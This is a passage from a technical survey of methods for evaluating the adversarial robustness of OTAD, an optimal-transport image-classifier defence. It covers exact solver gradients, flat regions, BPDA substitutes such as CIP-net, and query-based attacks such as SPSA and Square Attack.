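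The calculation is valid under three conditions. The first is strict complementarity, which requires every active constraint to have a positive multiplier. Without it, an arbitrarily small change in the input can alter the active set, and the solution may have different slopes on either side of that input. The second is strict convexity, meaning that Q is positive definite, which guarantees a single solution. Without it, there may be many equally good solutions, and the model's output may depend on which one the solver returns. The third is that the active constraints are linearly independent. Otherwise, the matrix is singular and the multipliers are not unique.

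Amos and Kolter prove that kinks are rare if Q is positive definite and the rows of A are linearly independent: the solution is then differentiable for all problem data except a set of measure zero. Networks of rectified linear units also have kinks, and PGD attacks them without difficulty. But numerical trouble can begin before an input reaches a kink. In *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*, Magoon, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied two parameters of a small QP and found that the linear system became severely ill-conditioned near the points where the active set changes. Small errors in the solution can then cause large errors in the gradient.

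### Software that supplies the derivative

A tester wants to attack the model as its designers run it, so a method for recovering the gradient should work with the original solver. OptNet, Amos and Kolter's 2017 system, depended on its own solver because it reused a matrix factorisation from that solver's final step. This let it differentiate the full set of KKT conditions, including those for inactive constraints, with almost no computation beyond the solve. Amos and Kolter considered the solver practical for fewer than about 1,000 variables, and OTAD's problem for MNIST is within that range, with 785.

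In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach from QPs to a much wider class of convex problems. Their software translates the problem into a cone program, a standard form that many solvers accept, and differentiates the optimality conditions of that form. The mathematics works with any cone-program solver. The user has to write the problem in a restricted grammar that, for example, forbids multiplying two quantities if both can change between calls. When the linear system has no unique solution, the software returns a least-squares answer, so an attacker gets a number even where the derivative does not exist. Agrawal and colleagues describe this answer as a heuristic quantity.

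Magoon and colleagues separated the derivative calculation from the solver. Their program, dQP, lets any QP solver find the solution, then lists as active every constraint whose slack is below a small tolerance. It builds the reduced linear system from that list, recovers the multipliers if the solver did not return them, and solves for the derivative. It works with more than 15 solvers, including MOSEK. In a test on 129 large sparse problems, dQP succeeded on all 129, the best competing program on 77, and OptNet's solver on 38.

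dQP's main weakness is how it decides which constraints are active. In one experiment, Magoon and colleagues stopped the solver at an error of 10⁻⁴ but counted a constraint as active only if its slack was below 10⁻⁷. The solver's error was a thousand times the threshold, and dQP misidentified the active set even far from any kink. An optional correction step recovered the right sets in this small example, and plain thresholding caused no trouble in their main experiments. A loose solver tolerance can therefore spoil an attacker's gradient while barely changing the model's predictions.

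*A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (ICML 2026) describes dXPP, a program that avoids a sharp division between active and inactive constraints. It also takes the solution from any solver that returns multipliers. It then replaces each constraint with a penalty that rises steeply when the constraint is violated, smooths the penalty's corner using a parameter δ, and differentiates the resulting unconstrained problem. As δ shrinks to zero, the computed derivative converges to the KKT derivative. On random QPs, the gradients differed from those of dQP by about 2 parts in 10 million for problems with 10 unknowns and about 5 parts in 10,000 for problems with 5,000 unknowns.

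At a kink, where strict complementarity fails, the smoothed system still has a unique answer. The function has two different one-sided slopes there, so this answer can serve as a search direction but is not a true derivative. Smoothing can also produce a small nonzero slope where the solution is flat. For the one-variable problem above at u = −1, the paper's formula with its standard settings gives a slope of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 0. This would make no difference in training, but PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it would take a full step towards the region where the output starts to change. Whether these small slopes point in useful directions in a problem with hundreds of variables is an open question.

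### The derivative of OTAD's output

OTAD solves two problems for each image, and an attacker needs to differentiate only the second. The first finds values u_i at the neighbours that satisfy inequality (15). The image x′ does not appear in that inequality, so the u_i are constant while the neighbour set stays the same. This helps the attacker, because any feasible values solve the first problem, so it has no unique solution to differentiate.

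The second problem, the QCP (16), produces z′. Its constraints are curved, so dQP does not apply to it as written, but a change of variable makes them straight. With l = 0, every constraint contains the same term ‖z′‖²/2L. Writing v = t + ‖z′‖²/2L moves this term into the objective and leaves

$$\min_{t,\,z'}\; t + \frac{\|z'\|^2}{2L}\quad\text{subject to}\quad t \ge c_i + \frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2L} - \frac{1}{L}\langle z_i, z'\rangle\ \text{ for every neighbour } i,$$

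with c_i = u_i + ⟨z_i, x′ − x_i⟩ as before. This is a QP. Its objective curves in every direction of z′ but not in t, so it narrowly misses the strict convexity that Magoon and colleagues assume. The reduced linear system nevertheless has a unique solution if strict complementarity holds and no active neighbour's feature is a combination, with coefficients summing to 1, of the others.

*dOPT* (Yang, Magoon and colleagues, 2026) handles curved constraints directly by replacing a convex problem near its solution with a simpler QP that has the same derivative. The QP's objective includes the curvature of each active constraint, weighted by its multiplier, because linearising the constraints alone would miss how the normal to a curved boundary changes direction along it. Each of OTAD's constraints has curvature 1/L and the multipliers sum to 1, so the total added curvature is 1/L whichever neighbours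 are active. The change of variable gives the same quadratic term.

For OTAD the answer is simple enough to write down. Let J now be the set of neighbours with active constraints, all with positive weight. For each of them, c_i + ‖z′ − z_i‖²/2L equals v. When the image moves by dx′, c_i changes by ⟨z_i, dx′⟩, and the equality between any two active neighbours i and j survives only if

$$\langle z_i - z_j,\; dz'\rangle = L\,\langle z_i - z_j,\; dx'\rangle .$$

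Since z′ is a weighted average of the active features, dz′ must be a combination of their differences. Together, the two facts determine it:

$$dz' = L\,\Pi\,dx',$$

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the differences z_i − z_j. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature, the gradient with respect to the image is LΠg. For other values of l, the derivative is lI + (L − l)Π, with Π built from the differences of z_i − l x_i.

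An attacker can compute this gradient from the stored features and the list of active neighbours, without running the solver again. Estimating it by changing one pixel at a time would take 784 extra solver runs for an MNIST image. Ten neighbours have at most nine independent differences, so at least 775 of the 784 dimensions of image space have no first-order effect on the feature. For OTAD-T, the formula gives the gradient with respect to the patch vectors, and ordinary backpropagation extends it to the pixels.

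General-purpose software could do the same job with less algebra. Agrawal and colleagues' package can express the QCP if the tester computes each c_i beforehand, because c_i contains a product of two quantities that change between queries. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (Healey, Nobel and Boyd, 2025) provides open-source code for problems with a quadratic objective and conic constraints, and OTAD's problem can be translated into this form. Yang and colleagues left this code out of their comparison because its gradients were inconsistent across solvers, so a tester who uses it should check a few gradients against finite differences. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) describes another solver for the same class, with built-in derivatives. It requires an invertible linear system, which it lacks at degenerate points, though at one kind of boundary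 it removes the singular direction before solving.

Computing the derivative also takes much less time than solving the problem. On random cone programs with 500 unknowns, Yang and colleagues' method took about 64 seconds to find a solution with MOSEK and 0.18 seconds to differentiate it. They list the method's reliance on accurate solutions as a limitation.

A tester can use a different solver for the QCP than the designers did. The height of the highest bowl is strongly convex in z′, so the QCP has only one solution, and any accurate solver will find it. The first problem has more than one solution, so a different solver may return a different one.

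### A correct gradient that is zero

In the one-variable example from the previous section, a training point at 0 has feature 0 and another at 1 has feature 1, with L = 2 and l = 0. Let u_1 = 0 and u_2 = 0.5, and write x for the input and z for the output. The QCP minimises v subject to

$$v \ge \tfrac14 z^2, \qquad v \ge x - 0.5 + \tfrac14 (z-1)^2 .$$

Up to x = 0.25, only the first constraint is active and the output is 0. Between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, both are active and the output is 2x − 0.5. From x = 0.75, only the second is active and the output is 1. The projection formula gives the same slopes. With two active neighbours, Π is the identity and the slope is L = 2. With one, there are no differences to span a space, so the slope is 0.

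Suppose the classifier assigns class A when z is below 0.5 and class B when it is above, which puts the class boundary at x = 0.5. At x = 0.1, all the conditions for differentiability hold and the exact gradient is zero, although increasing x by just over 0.4 changes the class. dQP would correctly return zero, and PGD started there would never move, however large its budget. This is gradient masking, but better software cannot fix it because the gradient is already correct.

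Random starting points help in one dimension. With a budget of 0.5, PGD starts between −0.4 and 0.6, and 35% of starts lie above 0.25, where the slope leads to the boundary. Random starts help much less in a 784-dimensional image space. A random perturbation of ℓ2 length ε moves the image by only about ε/28 along any particular direction, because 28 is the square root of 784. If leaving the flat region requires a move of 0.15 in one specific direction, a random perturbation typically needs a length of about 4.2.

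*You Shall Pass* (2023) explains such regions for convex problems where the input affects only the objective. Its theorem states that the solution cannot move, to first order, in the directions perpendicular to the active constraints. Each additional independent constraint removes a direction, and when none are left the gradient is zero whatever the loss. OTAD is such a problem when written as a QP over the neighbours' weights, because x′ then appears only in the linear part of the objective. Ten weights that sum to 1 can vary in nine directions. Each weight held at zero removes one, so when a single neighbour has all the weight, no directions are left and the feature is fixed.

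A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints. If the input affects only the objective, the solution stays at one corner of the allowed region until another corner becomes better, then jumps there. For example, minimising −uz with z between 0 and 1 gives z = 0 for every negative u and z = 1 for every positive u. The solution's derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker learns nothing from it even when it is computed correctly. In a QP, the objective is curved, so the solution can move smoothly along an edge or through the interior, and the gradient is informative there.

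As L grows, OTAD behaves more like a linear program, because L divides the quadratic term. In the example, a solver that picks the value u_2 puts the middle of the slope, and therefore the class boundary, at x = 1 − u_2. The table shows how L controls the slope's other properties.

| L | Slope where the output changes | Width of the sloped part | Possible positions of the class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
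| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 only |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

At L = 1, the smallest value that fits the two points, the output is z = x and has no flat part between them. As L increases above 1, the flat parts widen and the solver has more freedom in choosing u_2.

It is hard to predict from this example how many of OTAD's test images lie in flat regions. The original MNIST network was steeper than OTAD's L = 2 allows, so OTAD may have to relax the constants for neighbours from different classes. If the QCP then goes back to L = 2, as in the printed algorithm, the slope can cover the whole distance between two such neighbours and leave no flat part. An exact-gradient attack might work better on those images than on images that OTAD can fit without relaxing the constants. A tester can measure how many images lie in flat regions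 by counting the neighbours with positive weight at each image, since a count of 1 means that the exact gradient is zero.

### The solver's pick is part of the model

When L = 2, the solver may return any u_2 from 0.25 to 0.75, so the distance from an input at 0.1 to the class boundary can be anything from 0.15 to 0.65. With a budget of 0.3, an attack can succeed if u_2 is above 0.6 and must fail if it is below 0.6.

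Which solution the solver returns depends on the type of algorithm. A simplex method, which Gai and colleagues discuss for this step, searches among the corners of the feasible set, so in the example it would return 0.25 or 0.75. An interior-point method usually returns a point inside the set. Changing the package, its settings or possibly its version could therefore change which images an attacker can successfully attack. Two teams that test OTAD with different solvers may report different robust accuracies, each correct for the model that team ran.

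The order of the neighbours may also matter. When an attacker moves the image, two neighbours can swap places in the distance ranking while the set stays the same. The solver then receives the same inequalities in a new order and may return different feasible values, so the output could jump at a point where, mathematically, it should not change. A tester can check for this by shuffling the neighbours of a fixed image and comparing the resulting features.

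### Jumps that no derivative shows

The neighbour search causes larger jumps. Suppose the example has a third training point at −0.2, with feature 0, and OTAD uses K = 2 neighbours. An input below 0.4 then has −0.2 and 0 as its neighbours, both with feature 0, so the output and the gradient are zero. At x = 0.4, the points −0.2 and 1 are equally far away. Just beyond it, the neighbours are 0 and 1, and with u_2 = 0.5 the output jumps from 0 to 0.3, then rises with slope 2 to the class boundary at 0.5. If the solver had returned u_2 = 0.7, the output would have jumped from 0 to 0.7 and the class would have changed at x = 0.4.

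For inputs below 0.4, the solver's problem contains no information about the training point at 1, so no method of differentiating the QCP can reveal that point. Smoothing the constraints cannot reveal it either, because both stored features are 0 and so is every average of them. The attacker has to look outside the solver, at the stored training points or at the outputs for more distant inputs. This matters most for images whose neighbours all belong to one class. Their exact gradient may be nonzero, because features within a class differ, but following it cannot change the label until the neighbour set changes.

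OTAD's retry loop, which repeats the search for the u_i with relaxed constants until it succeeds, adds no jumps within a region that shares a neighbour set. The loop tests only inequality (15), which does not contain x′, so the number of retries can change only where the set does. The revised option of replacing a troublesome neighbour can create additional boundaries if the code chooses the replacement by its distance from the input, because the replacement can then change while the K nearest points stay the same.

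The derivative of OTAD's solver output is therefore missing only because it was not implemented. Agrawal and colleagues' software could have computed it five years before OTAD appeared, and the projection formula needs little more than the stored features. None of the three attacks Gai and colleagues list for the solver-based OTAD uses the solver's own derivative. Kinks are also a minor problem, because an attack almost never lands exactly on one. The flat regions and the jumps between neighbour sets are real obstacles. An exact-gradient attack is worth running on images with several active neighbours from different classes. But where the gradient is zero or the decisive training point lies outside the neighbour set, the attack's failure is not evidence that the image is safe.

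## Attacks that put an approximate gradient in the solver's place

In one of their attacks, Gai and colleagues replaced the derivative of OTAD's solver, which they did not compute, with the derivative of another function. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and Athalye and colleagues introduced it for models with a step whose derivative is missing or useless. The attacker usually loses some accuracy by using an approximation, but it can also help, because the exact gradient of a solver's output is sometimes zero at images where an attack could succeed.

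### Real model forwards, substitute backwards

Let g be the awkward step and f the rest of the model, so that the output for an image x is f(g(x)). The attacker chooses a differentiable function that resembles g and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the real model forwards, including the solver if g contains one, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss through f, starting at the true value g(x). When the calculation reaches g, use the derivative of the substitute instead.
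3. Treat the result as the gradient in an ordinary PGD update, and project the image back into the allowed region.

Errors in the substitute affect only the direction of each step, because the attacker always measures success on the real model. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another. They also found that BPDA often needs more iterations than attacks with exact gradients, because the direction of each step is slightly wrong.

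The simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. Athalye and colleagues justify it for defences that clean an image before classifying it, so that g(x) ≈ x. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, write out the chain rule behind it. With J for the matrix of derivatives of g,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f(y)\big|_{y=g(x)} \;\approx\; \nabla f(y)\big|_{y=g(x)} .$$

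The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one.

The approximation replaces the derivative of g with that of the identity, but the condition g(x) ≈ x constrains only the values of g. Rounding every pixel to one of 16 equally spaced levels moves it by at most 1/30, yet the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The approximation still works for perturbations that are large compared with the rounding steps, because over several levels the rounded value rises on average as fast as the pixel does. It would fail against a cleaning step that removed every perturbation within the budget, even though g(x) ≈ x would still hold.

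Qiu and colleagues deliberately broke the condition that g(x) be close to x by distorting images at random in ways that usually left the classifier's answer unchanged. They report that attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with averaging over the randomness. The identity approximates such a distortion poorly, so the attacks' failure is weak evidence that adversarial examples are rare.

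### What can replace OTAD's solver

An image and its OTAD feature have the same dimension, so an attack could replace the solver with the identity map when computing gradients, but nothing in the method makes the feature close to the image. Gai and colleagues used the identity for the image-cleaning defences in their comparison. For OTAD they used the original network, which had produced the stored features. The network and the solver give the same values at the training points if the solver did not have to relax its constants, but their slopes can differ there. Elsewhere, both can differ.

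With this substitute, the solver has little influence on the attack's path. In a version of OTAD with two classes, a linear last layer and cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature always points along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The solver's answer affects only the gradient's length, which PGD with an ℓ2 budget discards. PGD therefore takes the same steps as it would on the original network alone, and the solver matters only when the attacker checks for success. With ten classes, the solver's scores determine how much weight each rival class gets, so the path can differ from the one PGD would take on the original network, but that network still supplies every derivative with respect to the pixels.

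BPDA on OTAD is therefore close to a transfer attack, where an attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Transfer from an ordinary network to a robust one tends to be weak. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked two networks with the same architecture, one trained to be robust. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, PGD run on the robust network itself fooled it on 32.2% of images, while examples made on the ordinary network fooled it on 0.4%. *RobustBlack* found that a robust model's gradients align better with those of other robust models than with those of ordinary ones, which likely explains the weak transfer.

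The original network also contains no information about the neighbour set. If all of an image's neighbours belong to one class, OTAD's label cannot change unless the neighbours change. A small perturbation can fool the original network without moving the image any closer to another class's training images. Athalye and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a detector based on distances to nearest neighbours, where following the gradient towards the current neighbours did not lead to a better set. When Gai and colleagues tested OTAD-T at a budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 86.1% under BPDA and 9.5% under an attack on the network that finds the neighbours.

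The one-variable example from the previous sections shows both a good and a bad substitute. An exact-gradient attack that starts at x = 0.1 never moves, although the class boundary is at x = 0.5. With the identity as substitute and steps of 0.1, the attack reaches x = 0.6 in five steps and changes the class. Now suppose the substitute is the original network, and that it computes x − 0.3 sin(2πx). This function matches the stored features at 0 and 1 exactly, but its slope at 0.1 is about −0.5, so BPDA moves left, away from the boundary, and gets stuck near −0.16. An exact optimal transport map in one dimension cannot have a negative slope, but a trained network can because it only approximates such a map.

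### Why the identity suits OTAD better than it should

The identity has an advantage on OTAD that does not depend on g(x) ≈ x. Let w be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature at image a, and let b = a + tw be the image after an identity step of any positive size t. If both images have the same neighbours and the same values u_i, and l = 0, the Lipschitz argument in the section on OTAD's design gives ⟨z_b − z_a, b − a⟩ ≥ ‖z_b − z_a‖²/L. Cross-entropy after a linear layer is a convex function of the feature, so

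$$\text{loss}(z_b)\;\ge\;\text{loss}(z_a)+\langle w,\,z_b-z_a\rangle\;\ge\;\text{loss}(z_a)+\frac{1}{tL}\|z_b-z_a\|^2 .$$

An identity step therefore never lowers the loss while the neighbour set stays the same, and it raises the loss whenever it moves the feature. Neither result is guaranteed for the original network.

The argument applies to the ResNet version of OTAD under an ℓ2 budget, before projection changes the step's direction. It does not cover ℓ∞ steps, which use only the signs of w, and it no longer holds once the neighbour set changes. Even so, the identity approximation keeps the image moving through flat regions, where an attack using the exact gradient would stop. A tester can add this attack to the one Gai and colleagues ran by changing only the backward pass.

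### BPDA is not gradient-free

BPDA avoids only the derivative of the solver. It still backpropagates through the classifier and the solver's substitute, and it needs the weights of both. A bad substitute can also give it a misleading gradient. Gai and colleagues nevertheless call BPDA a gradient-free attack, as do Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*.

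A table that contains BPDA and a random search compares a gradient-based attack with a gradient-free one, which can reveal masking. If the random search does better, the substitute is probably poor. A tester may miss this if BPDA is labelled gradient-free, because the table then seems to report two attacks of the same kind.

### Reparameterisation

Athalye and colleagues suggest another method for defences in which g runs an optimisation loop. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(s)) = h(s) for every s, and searches over s instead of the image. The attacker can then compute the gradient through h and the classifier, without differentiating the loop.

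Their example is Defense-GAN, which uses a trained image generator G. Before classifying an image, the defence runs gradient descent to find the closest image that G can produce. The attacker takes h = G and minimises

$$\|G(s)-x\|^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(s)),$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label and c sets the balance between the two aims. With 50,000 descent steps per image, which took under a minute, this always produced an image that fooled the classifier. The average distortion was about 1.4 times what the undefended classifier required. These images would defeat a perfect version of the defence, but they failed against the real one. Its descent is imprecise and moves even an image that G produced, so g(h(s)) = h(s) does not hold. Athalye and colleagues had to return to BPDA.

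OTAD's solver returns features, so it leaves no image unchanged. An attacker can still choose the solver's answer first and look for an image that produces it. If l = 0 and the attacker fixes the neighbour set, its values u_i and which neighbours have positive weight, the KKT conditions of the QCP are jointly linear in the image x′ and the weights λ. This is because the term ‖z′‖² is the same for every neighbour and cancels. The image must also keep these K nearest neighbours and give a rival class a score at least as high as the true one's, and both constraints are linear. Finding the closest such image is therefore an ordinary QP.

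Ten neighbours give at most 1,023 possible active sets, so an attacker could try them all for one neighbour set. Choosing which neighbour sets to try is harder because there are so many combinations. Sets that include nearby training images of another class are an obvious place to start. The attacker must then run the real OTAD on any image found this way to check that the solver returns the expected answer.

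### Training a network to imitate the solver

In OTAD-T-NN, a Transformer called CIP-net replaces both optimisation problems. Its input is one token for the embedded image, K for the image's neighbours and K for the neighbours' stored features, or 21 tokens when K = 10. For CIFAR-10, the network represents each token with 2,048 numbers and, after six blocks, outputs an estimate of the feature the solver would compute.

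To make the training data, Gai and colleagues take each training image x̃, exclude it from its own neighbour set and record the solver's answer, QCP(x̃). They then minimise

$$\sum_{\tilde x\in S}\left\|\text{CIP-net}\big(\tilde x,\,N_K(\tilde x),\,Z(\tilde x)\big)-\text{QCP}(\tilde x)\right\|^2,$$

where S is the training set and Z(x̃) contains the neighbours' features. At about two seconds per image, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take one solver about 27 hours. Afterwards CIP-net makes the whole model far faster, at 0.0046 seconds per image instead of 1.96.

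In a variant, the loss gives weight α to the solver's answer and 1 − α to the original network's feature. Robustness to a gradient attack fell as α fell, which suggests that CIP-net gains some of its robustness from imitating the solver.

This loss compares values on unaltered training images, but an attacker needs accurate slopes on perturbed ones. A stand-in with a small error in value can still have a large error in slope. If it differs from the solver by 0.01 sin(1000x), its value is off by at most 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. A smooth stand-in may also round off the solver's kinks and flat regions, which makes it less faithful but possibly more useful to an attacker.

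### Attacking the stand-in and transferring from it

OTAD-T-NN replaces OTAD-T's solver with an approximation, so an attack on it measures the robustness of a different model. To test OTAD-T itself, the attacker has to run it, with the real solver, on the adversarial images found on OTAD-T-NN. Any image that OTAD-T misclassifies is a genuine adversarial example for it, however inaccurate the approximation was. If few images transfer, either OTAD-T is more robust or the two models have different weak points.

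In their main text, Gai and colleagues report only the attack on the stand-in, OTAD-T-NN. It kept 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of three gradient-based attacks and one random search. They conclude that masked gradients are not the main reason for OTAD's robustness. The result supports that conclusion for the stand-in, but for the solver version only if the two models fail on similar images, which a transfer test would have measured.

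The stand-in is also not fully differentiable. CIP-net passes gradients to the embedded image, but choosing the K nearest training points is a discrete step. Backpropagation treats the neighbours as fixed, so AutoAttack's gradient-based parts can't account for how changing a pixel could change the neighbours. This omission matters because the attack on OTAD-T's neighbour search was strong. Gai and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a self-attention layer, the main component of CIP-net. That bound depends on the layer's weights and applies only to the stand-in.

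A third use of CIP-net would be as the substitute in BPDA, where the attack runs the solver in the forward pass and uses CIP-net's derivative in the backward pass. Unlike the original network, CIP-net takes the current neighbours as inputs. The table compares the options for a 20-step attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the average running times above and excluding the backward passes.

| Source of the gradient | Time running OTAD-T with its solver | Main weakness |
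|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative of the solver | 11 hours | Zero in flat regions |
| BPDA with the identity | 11 hours | Ignores which directions the solver suppresses |
| BPDA with the original network | 11 hours | Close to a transfer attack from an undefended model |
| BPDA with CIP-net | 11 hours | Slopes may be wrong even where values are right |
| Attack on OTAD-T-NN, then transfer | 33 minutes | May exploit errors that only CIP-net makes |

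None of these gradients accounts for changes in the neighbour set.

### How good a substitute has to be

For a small step from an image, the substitute's usefulness depends on the angle θ between its direction and the exact gradient. The step raises the loss by cos θ times as much as an equally long step along the gradient. A random direction in image space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. A substitute with a steady cosine of 0.2 raises the loss at a fifth of the best rate, which an attacker can offset by taking more steps. If the cosine is negative, the steps lower the loss, so taking more of them does not help.

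Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, measured how much a poor substitute for the exact gradient can weaken an attack. They attacked a classifier that applies random image transformations, restricted to 21 differentiable ones so that exact gradients were available. The classifier was 87% accurate on unaltered images. PGD reduced accuracy to 26% with exact gradients, to 41% with the identity as a substitute, and only to 65% with the most elaborate substitute, networks trained to imitate most of the transformations.

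They suggest four reasons, not all of which apply to CIP-net. Their substitute networks could not move pixels far enough to imitate a crop, whereas CIP-net receives all the information the solver uses. They also chained several substitutes, so a single bad one could spoil the gradient, but OTAD needs only one. The other two are more worrying for CIP-net. Training may have stopped at a poor fit, and the attack gave the networks partly transformed images although they had trained on untransformed ones. CIP-net also trained on unaltered images, so its gradients on perturbed images need checking.

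Exact gradients do not always produce the strongest attack either. Shor and colleagues studied classifiers that fit a small network to each image in ten optimisation steps and then classify the 512 fitted numbers. On MNIST at a budget of 4/256, accuracy was 94.9% when the attack backpropagated through all ten steps and 95.7% when it differentiated the optimality conditions. The second method was also slower, taking 14.0 seconds per image for up to 100 attack steps, against 9.8 seconds for full backpropagation. It assumes that the optimisation has converged, which ten steps rarely achieve. OTAD's solver runs until it meets its tolerance, so its exact derivative should be more reliable.

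Shor and colleagues report that an attack with an identity backward pass cut accuracy to 9.5%, about the level of guessing, while AutoAttack left it at 96.8% with the same budget. An eightfold larger budget lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 7.6%. An identity matrix cannot map between 784 pixels and 512 fitted numbers, and their account of the attack does not explain how they connected the two. A fault that corrupted the classifier's input could produce similar figures, so the result needs to be confirmed by running the unmodified model on the saved images.

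Recent work on image-cleaning defences often uses an approximate gradient to save computing resources. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking gradients through five cleaning steps of a 2 GB model took up to 25 GB of memory, and that an effective substitute is hard to find. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) also saves resources by treating cleaning as the identity function when computing gradients, although exact gradients exist. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the identity as ineffective against cleaning by diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses up to 200 attack steps to try to compensate for the identity's errors, which can help if the approximate gradient is weak but not if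 it consistently points in the wrong direction.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) bounds how much effectiveness PGD loses when its gradients come from a pruned copy of the language model. Under local regularity conditions, that loss depends on how much the removed neurons contributed, measured by their activation times their gradient. A substitute can therefore omit much of the model if it keeps the parts that matter for the attack. In OTAD, those parts include the neighbours from other classes, which the original network does not represent.

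A tester can check a substitute gradient by taking a short step in its direction and rerunning the solver to see whether the loss rises. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) makes a similar check by comparing backpropagated gradients with finite differences. The loss will not change in a flat region, so the tester also needs to try longer steps.

Spiking neural networks also need substitute derivatives, because their units emit all-or-nothing pulses. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the substitute used in training can make a network seem more robust than it is. It runs the attack separately with each of several substitutes and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. For OTAD, the original network, the identity, CIP-net and the exact derivative could form such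 a set, since each fails for a different reason.

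## How attacks search without gradients

An attacker can also search without derivatives by submitting an image, recording the model's output, and using it to choose the next image. This works on OTAD with its real solver because the attack needs only the solver's output. But each query requires a solver run, and some attacks need thousands of queries per image.

Score-based attacks usually condense the class scores into one number, the margin

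$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x),$$

where f_k(x) is the score of class k and y is the correct label. The margin is positive while the model answers correctly and negative once the attack has succeeded, so the attacker looks for the allowed image with the lowest margin. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) notes that the margin steers one such attack, Square Attack, towards the nearest class boundary, and that the search drifts if cross-entropy replaces it. A label-only attack has only the sign of the margin to work with.

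*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, uses "gradient-free" only for attacks that do not estimate a gradient. In the broader sense, the term also covers attacks that estimate one from the model's outputs, because they never backpropagate through the model.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The simplest estimate uses finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel by a small step h, reruns the model and divides the change in the margin by h:

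$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}(x) \approx \frac{m(x+h e_i)-m(x)}{h},$$

where e_i is an image with 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. One pass of the attack queries the current image, queries it again with each pixel raised in turn, and assembles the results into a gradient. It then takes a PGD step that lowers the margin. A pass takes 785 queries for an MNIST image and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. Twenty passes on one CIFAR-10 image would keep OTAD-T's solver busy for about 33 hours.

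SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all the pixels at once and needs two queries, whatever the size of the image. The attacker draws a pattern Δ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, adds it to the image and subtracts it, each time scaled by a small number c, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{m(x+c\Delta)-m(x-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta .$$

For small c, the fraction is the slope of the margin along Δ, which combines the contributions of all the pixels. Multiplying it by Δ_i leaves pixel i's contribution unchanged and gives every other contribution a random sign, so those average out over many patterns. The attacker averages several estimates, takes a PGD step and draws new patterns.

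A single SPSA estimate points in an almost random direction. If the attacker averages the estimates from n pairs of queries on an image with d pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the average and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d − 1)). With 16 pairs, or 32 queries, the cosine is 0.14 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10. A short step on MNIST then lowers the margin at 14% of the best possible rate. Finite differences need 785 queries for one accurate step, so SPSA still makes about three and a half times as much progress per query.

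Both methods need scores that change when the image changes slightly, so models that round or randomise their scores defeat them. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) points out that gradient masking also affects black-box attacks built on finite differences. Suya and colleagues call gradient estimation illogical for non-differentiable models, which is too strong for OTAD because its output has a derivative at almost every image. An estimate can recover that derivative, but it will be zero wherever the derivative is zero.

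### Random search with squares

Square Attack drops the gradient and tries random changes. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering the original values by the full ε. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a square at a random position, with a side length taken from a fixed schedule.
2. In each colour channel, set all the pixels in the square to their original values plus ε, or all of them to their original values minus ε, choosing the sign at random.
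3. Run the model. Keep the change if the margin falls, and discard it otherwise.

Every proposal changes every pixel by the full budget, except where a pixel reaches black or white. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have this form.

The squares shrink as the search proceeds. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves a square's share of the image after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 image with a starting share of 5%, the side length falls from 7 pixels to 5, 4, 3, 2 and finally 1. The attack rescales this schedule in proportion to the query limit. A 500-query run therefore reaches small squares much sooner than a 2,000-query run, so it is not equivalent to the first 500 queries of the longer run.

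An ℓ2 limit needs a different proposal, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image. The attack picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed ℓ2 norm in the other. The new perturbation there has two peaks of opposite sign and shrinks with distance from them. The whole perturbation still has ℓ2 norm ε before the attack clips pixel values to the valid range.

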